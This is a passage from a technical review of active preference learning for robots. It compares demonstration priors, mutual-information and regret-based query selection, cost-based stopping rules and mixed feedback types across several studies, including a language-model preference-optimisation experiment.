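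These reductions are large for a person who would otherwise watch 10 to 25 more pairs of clips, but the exact numbers are less certain. Palan and colleagues describe runs of 25 comparisons, so the figures of 30 and 35 must come from longer runs or from extrapolation, and the paper doesn't say which. Each task also used a single set of true weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reduction varies from person to person.

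The choice of objective may also have exaggerated the benefit of the demonstration. All these learners used volume removal, so those without a demonstration began with an arbitrary question. A learner using mutual information would have asked a better first question and might have gained less from the demonstration.

We also can't conclude from these numbers that each comparison taught the learner two or three times as much. In Driver, the result would be the same if the demonstration gave the learner a head start equal to 20 comparisons and left its later progress unchanged, or if it made every answer three times as informative. Separating these explanations requires a learner that receives the demonstration's information but doesn't use it to choose questions.

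### Better questions or a head start?

Bıyık and colleagues ran that comparison to test the theorem. They used the same four tasks and prepared pool as in their comparison of the two objectives, chose questions by mutual information and allowed "About Equal" answers. Simulated people with 100 different random rewards took part in three conditions:

- **Demonstration first:** the learner starts from one demonstration and then chooses 15 questions.
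- **Demonstration last:** the learner chooses 15 questions without seeing the demonstration. After each answer, the researchers add the demonstration to a copy of the belief and measure the alignment score.
- **No demonstration:** the learner uses only the 15 answers.

The learner chooses its questions in the same way in the last two conditions, so the difference between them shows what the demonstration contributes by itself. The difference between the first two shows how much the questions improve when the learner can take the demonstration into account.

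Leaving out the demonstration lowered the alignment score significantly, especially after only a few questions. Putting the demonstration before the questions instead of after them raised the score slightly but consistently in all four tasks. Most of the benefit therefore came from the information in the demonstration itself, although having it first also made the questions slightly better, as the theorem would suggest.

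The setup favoured finding an effect of order. Bıyık and colleagues explain that they used only one demonstration because adding more tends to raise the score in both orders and leave very little difference between them. The demonstrations were also flawless. If a demonstration were poor, the learner would do better to ignore it when choosing questions, and the order might matter more, with comparisons first giving the better result.

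However, the learner gave the demonstration little weight, with β set to only 0.2. A prior that gave it more weight could have changed the questions more. The experiment measured alignment rather than bits of information, so it can't establish exactly how informative each answer was, but it comes closer than the others to testing whether a demonstration prior makes comparisons more informative.

### Letting the learner decide what to request

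*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) provides independent evidence about the order. In its experiment, the learner chose at each step whether to request a demonstration or a comparison. It trained on four grid worlds of 25 by 25 squares, where the reward depended on each square's amounts of red, green and blue, and the researchers tested its learned rewards on four other grids. They averaged the results over 50 true rewards, with ten requests each.

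The best choice was demonstrations at first and comparisons later. A learner that could use both ended with better rewards than one limited to demonstrations, and reached them with fewer requests than one limited to comparisons. The paper presents these results as support for the fixed order that Palan and colleagues had chosen by hand.

Demonstrations quickly reduced the set of plausible rewards and then stopped helping, while comparisons continued to help at a slower rate. The switch to comparisons happened because the value of another demonstration had fallen further than the value of another comparison, not because comparisons had become more informative.

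Two features of the experiment favoured demonstrations early on. The simulated people demonstrated perfectly, and the learner used each demonstration to rule out every reward under which another path would have been better. The selection rule also set a stricter standard for comparisons, because it scored a comparison by its worst answer but a demonstration by the set of rewards it would leave on average.

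When people are less reliable, comparisons can be the better choice from the start. Ghosal and colleagues used a simple environment where a person either chooses freely among all the options, as in a demonstration, or picks between two. Starting from a uniform belief, they calculated how much uncertainty would remain after each kind of feedback. Comparisons reduced uncertainty more at low β, where the person chooses less reliably, and the advantage switched sharply to demonstrations at around β = 1. How much demonstrations reveal before any comparisons are asked, and whether one demonstration is worth many comparisons, as is commonly assumed, therefore depend on how well the person demonstrates.

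### One demonstration with comparisons, or five demonstrations

The study with the physical Fetch robot instead tested whether comparisons are worth adding at all. Each participant trained the robot once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and once with five demonstrations alone. Palan and colleagues chose these amounts so that a simulated person would reach a similar alignment score with both systems. They also varied which system participants used first.

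After training, the robot learned the task with each reward function. Participants then watched three of its movements for each system in a layout it hadn't trained on. They judged the DemPref robot significantly better at the task, and significantly more of them would choose DemPref to train a robot again (p = 0.0201 for both).

Since the two systems performed about equally well for simulated people, the gap probably comes from something the simulation left out. The most obvious candidate is the difficulty of steering the arm, which affects five demonstrations more than it affects one. The robots trained on demonstrations alone also put too much weight on avoiding the block, so the result is partly due to how the learner interpreted the demonstrations.

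Later demonstrations seem to replace far fewer comparisons than the first. In the simulated Fetch task, the first demonstration replaced about ten comparisons. In the design of the user study, the next four together replaced 15, or fewer than four each. This is a rough calculation from two different simulations, but it fits how DemPref's prior works, since further demonstrations of the same task mostly repeat what the first one showed.

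The study is good evidence that people prefer a robot trained with comparisons to one trained only on their demonstrations. But because no group answered comparisons without a demonstration, it provides no evidence about whether the demonstration made the comparisons more informative, or whether 15 comparisons alone would have been enough.

### Many demonstrations leave smaller differences to ask about

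A theoretical result shows that a learner can need fewer questions even when each one is less informative. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) studies a learner called BRIDGE, which first imitates n expert demonstrations and then asks for comparisons. BRIDGE uses the demonstrations to define a set of policies that should contain the expert's, rather than to set a prior over rewards. It then compares only policies from that set.

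They measure performance by regret, the total amount by which the compared policies fall short of the best one. Over T comparisons, their bound on the regret grows in proportion to

√T · √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n γ)

ignoring some constants and logarithmic factors. Here γ is the smallest probability with which the expert visits any of the situations they visit at all. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound falls to zero as n grows.

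The bound falls because the set of policies shrinks. Macuglia and colleagues show that the largest difference in average features between any two policies in the set is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. With a linear reward, the largest difference in average reward shrinks at the same rate. If each policy always produces the same trajectory, quadrupling the number of demonstrations halves the largest reward difference the learner can ask about. When differences are small, this cuts the most information an answer can provide to about a quarter.

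After the demonstrations, the learner needs fewer comparisons because it has fewer policies left to rule out and because choosing the wrong one now does little harm. Both help the user, but each answer is noisier and gives less information than it would have without the demonstrations.

In two small discrete environments and two simulated robot tasks, BRIDGE had lower total regret than imitation alone or comparisons alone. The benefit depended heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. In a grid world, 80 clean demonstrations narrowed the candidate policies to 29% of the original set, and 1,000 narrowed them to 8%. With 10% of the demonstrated actions replaced by random ones, 66% of the policies remained after either number of demonstrations. With 20% replaced, 92% remained after 80 demonstrations and 95% after 1,000, so the extra demonstrations didn't narrow the search.

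In the robot tasks, Macuglia and colleagues also tried three ways of choosing which policies to compare. One picked the pair with the greatest uncertainty, and another compared the current best policy with a random one. The second of these did slightly better, but all three performed similarly, so careful selection added little once demonstrations had narrowed the set of policies.

### Random selection and strong priors in language models

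*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale in language models. The researchers tested whether choosing comparisons helps when a model already has a strong prior from training on web text. They first trained each model to imitate good responses, then improved it with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred responses more likely without learning a separate reward function. The model generated several responses to each prompt, and another AI model judged selected pairs.

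One learner chose pairs at random. The active learner first chose the prompts where the model's responses were most uncertain, then the pairs whose responses differed most in the reward implied by the model. The researchers used four models with up to 7 billion parameters, datasets covering harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, and several judges.

Random selection had a higher average win rate against the starting model than active selection in 17 of the 27 reported combinations. For the largest model, with GPT-5 as the judge, random selection won 54.7% of the time and active selection won 49.0%. Active selection also took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per round compared with 9.

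Active selection did help in some fragile cases. When one small model was trained for harmlessness with a safety-focused judge, random selection reduced its accuracy on standard benchmarks by almost 10 percentage points on average, though results varied greatly between runs. Active selection left its accuracy unchanged. But in one of the instruction-following tests, it was active selection that caused a similar drop. Neither pattern is firm because each condition had only three runs.

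The two-stage process resembles DemPref's. The model first imitates good responses, which serve as the demonstrations, and comparisons then refine the result. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs work well because the model's own responses are already relevant and varied. A robot that plans trajectories from a good demonstration prior would be in a similar position, since nearly all its pairs would show competent behaviour. Random pairs are much less useful to a robot choosing from a pool of random movements.

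However, the active learner in this study didn't use mutual information. It had no probability distribution over reward weights, and it selected pairs with a large difference in estimated reward. The answers to such queries are predictable, so the queries would often score poorly on mutual information. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection method, so their result doesn't show that a better one would fail.

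Uninformative questions also matter less for a language model, which can learn from thousands of pairs that an AI judge labels cheaply. A participant in the Fetch study answered 15 questions in total, so each wasted question used up a noticeable part of the session. The finding is a good reason to include random selection as a baseline in any test of DemPref with a strong prior, but it is weak evidence that a robot with one demonstration and a busy user should choose its questions at random.

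## Choosing questions by their effect on behaviour, and deciding when to stop

Starting from a demonstration can reduce the number of comparisons a learner needs, but it may still ask about details that don't affect what the robot does. Choosing questions by mutual information favours any reduction in uncertainty about the weights, even when all the plausible weights lead to the same behaviour. It also gives the learner no way to tell when it has asked enough.

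### Different weights, same behaviour

Suppose a demonstration has shown that a person wants the arm close to the goal and low. Four weight vectors for goal distance and height remain equally probable. Because of clutter on the table, the arm can make only two movements, a direct one with features (2, 5) and a low one with features (6, 1).

| Candidate weights | Reward of the direct movement | Reward of the low movement | Better movement |
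|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.9, −0.1) | −2.3 | −5.5 | Direct |
| (−0.8, −0.2) | −2.6 | −5.0 | Direct |
| (−0.7, −0.3) | −2.9 | −4.5 | Direct |
| (−0.2, −0.8) | −4.4 | −2.0 | Low |

The belief has 2 bits of entropy, but only 0.81 bits are uncertainty about which movement is better. The other 1.19 bits are uncertainty about which of the first three candidates is right, and all three favour the direct movement.

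Suppose people answer without error and the learner can ask one of two questions. One separates the first two candidates from the last two and gives 1 bit of information. The other separates the fourth candidate from the rest and gives 0.81 bits, so a learner that maximises mutual information would ask the first. Without asking anything, the robot would choose the direct movement and lose 0.6 units of reward on average. The 1-bit question reduces this loss to 0.4, because half the time the learner still can't tell the third candidate from the fourth. The 0.81-bit question reduces the loss to zero.

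A good demonstration can make this kind of waste more common. If the person demonstrates flawlessly and the learner uses the full likelihood with a high β, nearly all the probability is on weights that make the demonstrated movement the best in that layout. More questions can then improve behaviour only in other layouts.

### Maximum regret

In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) illustrated the problem in the Driver simulation by drawing 3,000 random weight vectors. The errors in the weights were evenly spread, but the errors in the resulting drives clustered around a few values.

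They therefore score questions by regret, which is how much the person loses if the robot acts on the wrong weights. Let ξ_A be the best trajectory for weights ω_A, and ξ_B the best for ω_B. The learner picks the two weight vectors that maximise

b(ω_A) b(ω_B) [R_A(ξ_A) − R_A(ξ_B) + R_B(ξ_B) − R_B(ξ_A)]

and asks the person to compare ξ_A with ξ_B. The first two terms in the brackets are the regret if ω_A is true and the robot acts on ω_B, and the last two are the regret in the opposite case. Wilde and colleagues measure regret as a ratio of costs. The version here, which uses differences in reward, comes from *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. With a linear reward, the expression in brackets simplifies to (ω_A − ω_B) · ψ.

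In the example, the first and last candidates form the highest-scoring pair, with regrets of 3.2 and 2.4. The learner shows the direct and low movements, and the answer settles which one the robot should use. Two candidates with the same best trajectory score zero, so the learner never pairs them while other candidates still disagree about the best trajectory. The questions also tend to be easy to answer, because each option is the best under one candidate and much worse under the other.

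Wilde and colleagues compared this objective with mutual information in three simulations, each with ten questions and 200 runs. The Extended Driver simulation adds features such as acceleration and minimum speed. In the Mobile simulation, a robot plans routes through a building where the user has marked 18 areas as desirable or undesirable. An error of 0.05 means the robot's behaviour was 5% worse than the best possible.

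| Simulation | Error in behaviour with maximum regret | Error in behaviour with mutual information | Average probability of a correct answer (regret, then mutual information) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Lower from questions 2 to 8 | Slightly lower at the end | 0.94 and 0.84 |
| Extended Driver | Mean and median near 0 by question 8 | Median about 0.05 after ten questions | 0.96 and 0.92 |
| Mobile | Near 0 in almost all runs after five questions | Mean still about 0.15 at question 8 | 0.99 and 0.99 |

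In Driver, choosing questions by mutual information recovered the weights more accurately but hardly improved the driving. The method's disadvantage appeared in the two tasks with more features, where there is more to learn that doesn't affect the best behaviour.

In the driving tasks, the regret learner also compared optimal drives, while the mutual-information learner chose from random ones. But Wilde and colleagues report that giving the mutual-information learner optimal drives didn't change the results. In Mobile, both learners used the same planned routes. Better trajectories therefore don't explain all of the regret learner's advantage.

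Their results also cast doubt on the weight-alignment score as a measure of success. They generated 200 estimates for each of 40 simulated users and tested the resulting drives with the other car in five new starting positions. The error in behaviour in the new scenarios had a correlation of 0.92 with the error in behaviour in the original one, but only 0.28 with the error in the weights. In Mobile, neither measure predicted performance on new routes, because a route provides no information about areas it doesn't pass near.

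Maximum regret also has weaknesses. The learner needs a planner that can find the best trajectory for any weights, and this planning is slow for a complex robot. The score uses the probabilities of only two candidates, so it doesn't account for how many others the answer would rule out. It also doesn't protect against a misleading demonstration. Suppose the prior gives the true weights a probability of 1 in 404 and splits the rest evenly between two wrong candidates. The learner would ask about the true weights only if the regret between them and a wrong candidate were about 200 times the regret between the two wrong ones.

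### Letting the designer define similar behaviour

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* lets the designer choose a function f(ω, ω′) that measures how similarly two reward functions behave. The learner then asks the question after which it expects two reward functions sampled from its updated belief to be most similar, on average, according to f.

Computed directly, this would require new samples for every possible answer. Bayes' rule avoids that by reweighting samples from the current belief, which gives the score

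Σ_q E[P(q | Q, ω) P(q | Q, ω′) f(ω, ω′)] / p(q)

The expectation is over two independent draws, ω and ω′. In the arm example, let f be 1 if two candidates favour the same movement and 0 otherwise. Before any question, two draws agree with probability 0.625. The 1-bit question raises this to 0.75 and the 0.81-bit question raises it to 1, so the learner asks the 0.81-bit question, whose answer determines the favoured movement.

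This method takes more computation because 1,000 samples form a million ordered pairs, though the learner can average over a random selection of them. Unlike maximum regret, it needs a planner only if the designer's f requires one.

The paper tests three choices of f:

- **Log-likelihood** measures how well each reward function predicts the answers that the other would give to a set of comparisons.
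- **EPIC distance** measures the difference between two reward functions after removing changes that can't affect the best policy.
- **ρ-projection** compares the softmax probabilities that the two reward functions assign to a fixed set of trajectories.

The designer can take the comparisons or trajectories from the setting where the robot will work, even if the questions come from somewhere else. All three experiments used this option. In a synthetic task, ten of the 15 features had a different distribution in the new setting. In a feeding task, the learner asked about one model of robot arm and had to learn where a different model should hold the spoon. In a language task, it asked about comments on a veterinary forum and had to judge the quality of those on a philosophy forum.

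The behaviour-based objectives beat mutual information on every measure reported in the three experiments. The best choice of f was usually the one that matched the measure of success, but in the language task log-likelihood ended up ahead of ρ-projection even on the ρ-projection measure.

These tests favoured the new method, because mutual information doesn't account for where the robot will use the reward. They don't show how large the advantage would be if training and deployment were alike. All the answers were simulated. The learners also started from an uninformative prior, as they did in the maximum-regret experiments, so the advantage after a demonstration remains untested.

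The paper also shows that mutual information is a special case of its score, obtained by replacing f with the logarithm of the updated belief. It proves that greedy selection has a guarantee when the objective is adaptively submodular, but doesn't show that any of its three measures satisfies this condition.

### Which objective to use

In their article on APReL, Bıyık and colleagues recommend choosing questions by regret or Thompson sampling to find the best behaviour, and by mutual information to learn the reward function itself. Thompson sampling shows trajectories that are best under weights drawn at random from the belief.

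This distinction matters most when the robot will face new situations. An objective based on behaviour in a range of layouts could reveal a mistake like the Fetch robots' excessive avoidance of the block, which an objective based only on the training layout could miss because the robot may behave well there.

Recent work hasn't settled on one objective. *Asking Smarter Questions* and *CRED* both use mutual information. *CRED* wastes fewer questions because it compares trajectories planned for different weights, and two weight vectors with the same best trajectory produce a pair that scores zero. Zhou and Biyik found that mutual information worked best of three objectives for neural-network rewards, but none of the three measured behaviour.

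*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction for demonstrations. Its learner chooses the state from which an expert should start. A learner that chooses states to gain information about the reward may request demonstrations to determine exactly how bad certain states are, even though its policy already avoids them. Under the paper's main objective, such requests are unnecessary because they wouldn't improve the policy.

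Researchers are also starting to use regret to measure success in studies with people. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) reports regret, averaged over the robot's belief, for 101 online participants. To isolate each participant's contribution, the study adds up the fall in regret over the rounds that participant taught.

### Questions that mislead people about what the robot knows

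People also use a robot's questions to judge what it has learned. Habibian and colleagues give the example of a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. Its most informative question might compare a low movement that stacks the dishes with a high one that doesn't. The robot would learn a lot about height from the answer, but a person watching might conclude that it still hasn't learned where the dishes go.

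The researchers model this inference by summarising the robot's knowledge in a vector z*. For each weight vector in its belief, the robot finds the best trajectory. The vector z* contains the average of each feature over these trajectories and its standard deviation. A feature with a small standard deviation is one the robot is sure about. The model assumes that people expect a question Q to resemble what the robot knows:

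P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the means and standard deviations of the features in the question. Suppose the robot's best trajectories all have a stacking error of 0, and their heights average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A question that shows two correctly stacked movements at heights 0.2 and 0.8 matches these means and standard deviations exactly, so the exponential is 1. If the higher movement has a stacking error of 1 instead, the exponential falls to 0.61.

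The proposed remedy adds a second term to the objective:

maximise I(ω; q) + λ b_H(z*)

The term b_H(z*) is the probability a person would assign to the robot's true state of knowledge after seeing its last few questions. The researchers recommend λ = 1 and assume that people remember at least three questions. As mutual information falls, the second term matters more, so later questions increasingly show what the robot has learned.

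In simulations with an arm and a car, people learned no more about the robot's knowledge from questions chosen by mutual information alone than from random questions. The robot learned no more from questions chosen only to reveal its knowledge than from random ones. Questions chosen with the combined objective did well for both purposes.

Habibian and colleagues then had ten people teach a Fetch robot three tasks, with eight questions per task for each objective. Participants found the combined objective's questions easier, more revealing and better focused. Their ratings of the learned behaviour didn't differ significantly between objectives, but ten participants may have been too few to detect a modest difference.

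A second study tested whether ten other people could tell when to stop. They taught the robot to stack dishes and could deploy it after any question, up to twelve. The robot had usually learned enough after two to four questions. When questions were chosen by mutual information alone, participants never felt confident enough to deploy it and answered all twelve. With the combined objective, they stopped after about six.

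In another task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. Participants noticed this with the combined objective, but with mutual information alone they were unsure whether the robot had learned each preference, even the ones it had. This is a serious drawback if the person decides when training ends. Even with the combined objective, participants answered two to four more questions than necessary, so there is still a case for letting the learner decide when to stop.

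### Putting a price on each question

The 2020 article by Bıyık and colleagues gives the learner a way to decide by subtracting a cost from the value of each question:

maximise I(ω; q) − c(Q)

The cost c(Q) can represent the person's time, the number of similar questions they have already answered, or how hard the question is to interpret. It must be in bits so that the learner can compare it with the information the question provides. For example, a designer who would accept ten minutes of questions to gain one bit should set c(Q) to 0.1 bits for a one-minute question. The learner should then ask a one-minute balanced question that provides 0.14 bits, but not a near-tie that provides 0.002 bits.

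The rule is to stop when every available question costs more than it is worth. Bıyık and colleagues state that this is optimal, and their proof has three steps:

1. Take any list of further questions. The chain rule splits the total information into what each answer adds to the ones before it.
2. Mutual information is submodular, so on average each question adds no more after the earlier answers than it would if the learner asked it now.
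3. If every question would lose value now, the total for the list must also be negative.

In the other direction, if some question is worth at least its cost, asking it doesn't lose value on average.

They tested the rule with simulated people in the linear system, Driver, Tosser and Fetch. Their cost function favoured questions that mainly vary one feature, because these may be easier to interpret:

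c(Q) = ε − (largest feature difference) + (second-largest feature difference)

Both differences are absolute values. To set ε, the researchers simulated 100 people and noted when three consecutive alignment scores fell within a band 0.02 wide. They calculated the ε that would make the rule stop at that point for each person, then tested the average on 100 others. In all four tasks, the rule stopped near the point where total information minus total cost was highest. A constant cost gave similar results.

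This suggests that the rule rarely stops much too early or too late in these tasks. But the researchers needed the true weights to see when learning had levelled off, and a designer working with real people wouldn't know them. The experiment shows that the rule works when the penalty for each question is set well, but not how to set it.

### When the rule stops too soon

The proof considers only lists of questions fixed in advance, but a real learner can choose its second question after hearing the first answer. This matters in the four-candidate example, where the answer about feature 3 determines whether to ask about feature 1 or feature 2 next.

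Suppose a question about feature 3 provides 1 bit and costs 1.1, perhaps because the clips are long. Questions about features 1 and 2 each provide 0.5 bits and cost 0.6. No other questions are available.

| Plan | Information (bits) | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about feature 3 only | 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Ask about feature 1 or feature 2 only | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Ask about feature 3, then always feature 1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | −0.2 |
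| Ask about feature 3, then the feature this person cares about | 2 | 1.7 | +0.3 |

Every first question has a net value of −0.1 bits, so the rule stops without asking any. Yet the last plan identifies the person's weights and has a net value of 0.3 bits, because once the learner knows the answer about feature 3, the right follow-up provides 1 bit instead of 0.5.

The theorem is therefore correct for fixed lists of questions but not for a learner that adapts. The proof would need adaptive submodularity to cover adaptive learners, and mutual information lacks that property. Half of the theorem still holds for them, since a learner has no reason to stop while some question is worth asking on its own, but stopping may be a mistake even when no single question is.

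The learner could reduce this risk by looking two questions ahead before it stops. With a shortlist of 200 two-way questions, it would have to score 80,000 combinations of first question, answer and follow-up. Looking two questions ahead would prevent the mistake in the example if the shortlist contained the right questions, but it would miss a benefit that appears only after a third question.

A demonstration can also help by showing what the person wants for feature 3. The right follow-up then provides 1 bit of information, which is above the 0.6-bit threshold for asking, so the learner asks it. But in the earlier case with three misleading demonstrations, the question that would expose the error had an expected information gain of only 0.025 bits. With a threshold of 0.1 bits, the learner wouldn't ask it, and if no other question exceeded the threshold, it would stop while almost certain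 of the wrong weights.

The rule can also stop too late. In the example with the direct and low movements, suppose the person says they prefer the direct one. Three candidates remain, and a question that separates one of them from the other two still provides 0.92 bits. The learner asks it whenever the penalty for asking is below 0.92 bits, even though the answer can't change what the robot does. A rule that compared the penalty with the expected fall in regret would stop here.

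### Another comparison or another demonstration?

If the learner can also request demonstrations, it can apply the same reasoning to them. *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) describes how INQUIRE does this for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and good-or-bad ratings.

INQUIRE treats each kind of feedback as a choice from a set. In a comparison, the person chooses between two trajectories. In a demonstration, they choose from every trajectory they could have produced, which the learner approximates with a random sample. The learner can then calculate the mutual information of each request in the same way. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, a demonstration could provide up to about 10 bits, while a comparison could provide up to 1.

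To account for effort, Callaghan divides the information by the logarithm of a cost: 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a rating. The logarithm shrinks the differences between these costs, so a demonstration needs only 1.3 times as much information as a comparison to be chosen, even though its cost is twice as high. Dividing by the cost also means that no request has a negative value, so INQUIRE can rank requests but can't determine when the learner should stop.

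When cost was ignored, INQUIRE requested one demonstration and then switched to comparisons in all three simulated tasks that allowed demonstrations, though in Lunar Lander it occasionally went back to demonstrations. It thus chose roughly the order that DemPref fixes in advance. When cost was included, it asked for more ratings, at stages that varied by task.

On average, INQUIRE learned more accurate rewards than DemPref or learners limited to one kind of feedback. Its advantage was clearest when all 20 requests had to start from the same state. Repeated demonstrations are then nearly identical, so a second one adds little information. Choosing a new starting state, as in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, could make another demonstration more useful, but INQUIRE can't choose its starting states.

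The simulated teacher made no mistakes, and the learner assumed the same high rationality coefficient, β = 20, for every kind of feedback. This favours demonstrations, which are the hardest kind to give well. Callaghan suggests using a separate β for each kind. The calculations by Ghosal and colleagues suggest that someone who struggles with the controls might do better to start with comparisons.

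By a rough estimate from the DemPref results, each robot arm demonstration after the first replaces fewer than four comparisons. If giving another demonstration takes as much effort as answering four comparisons, the comparisons are a better use of the person's time.
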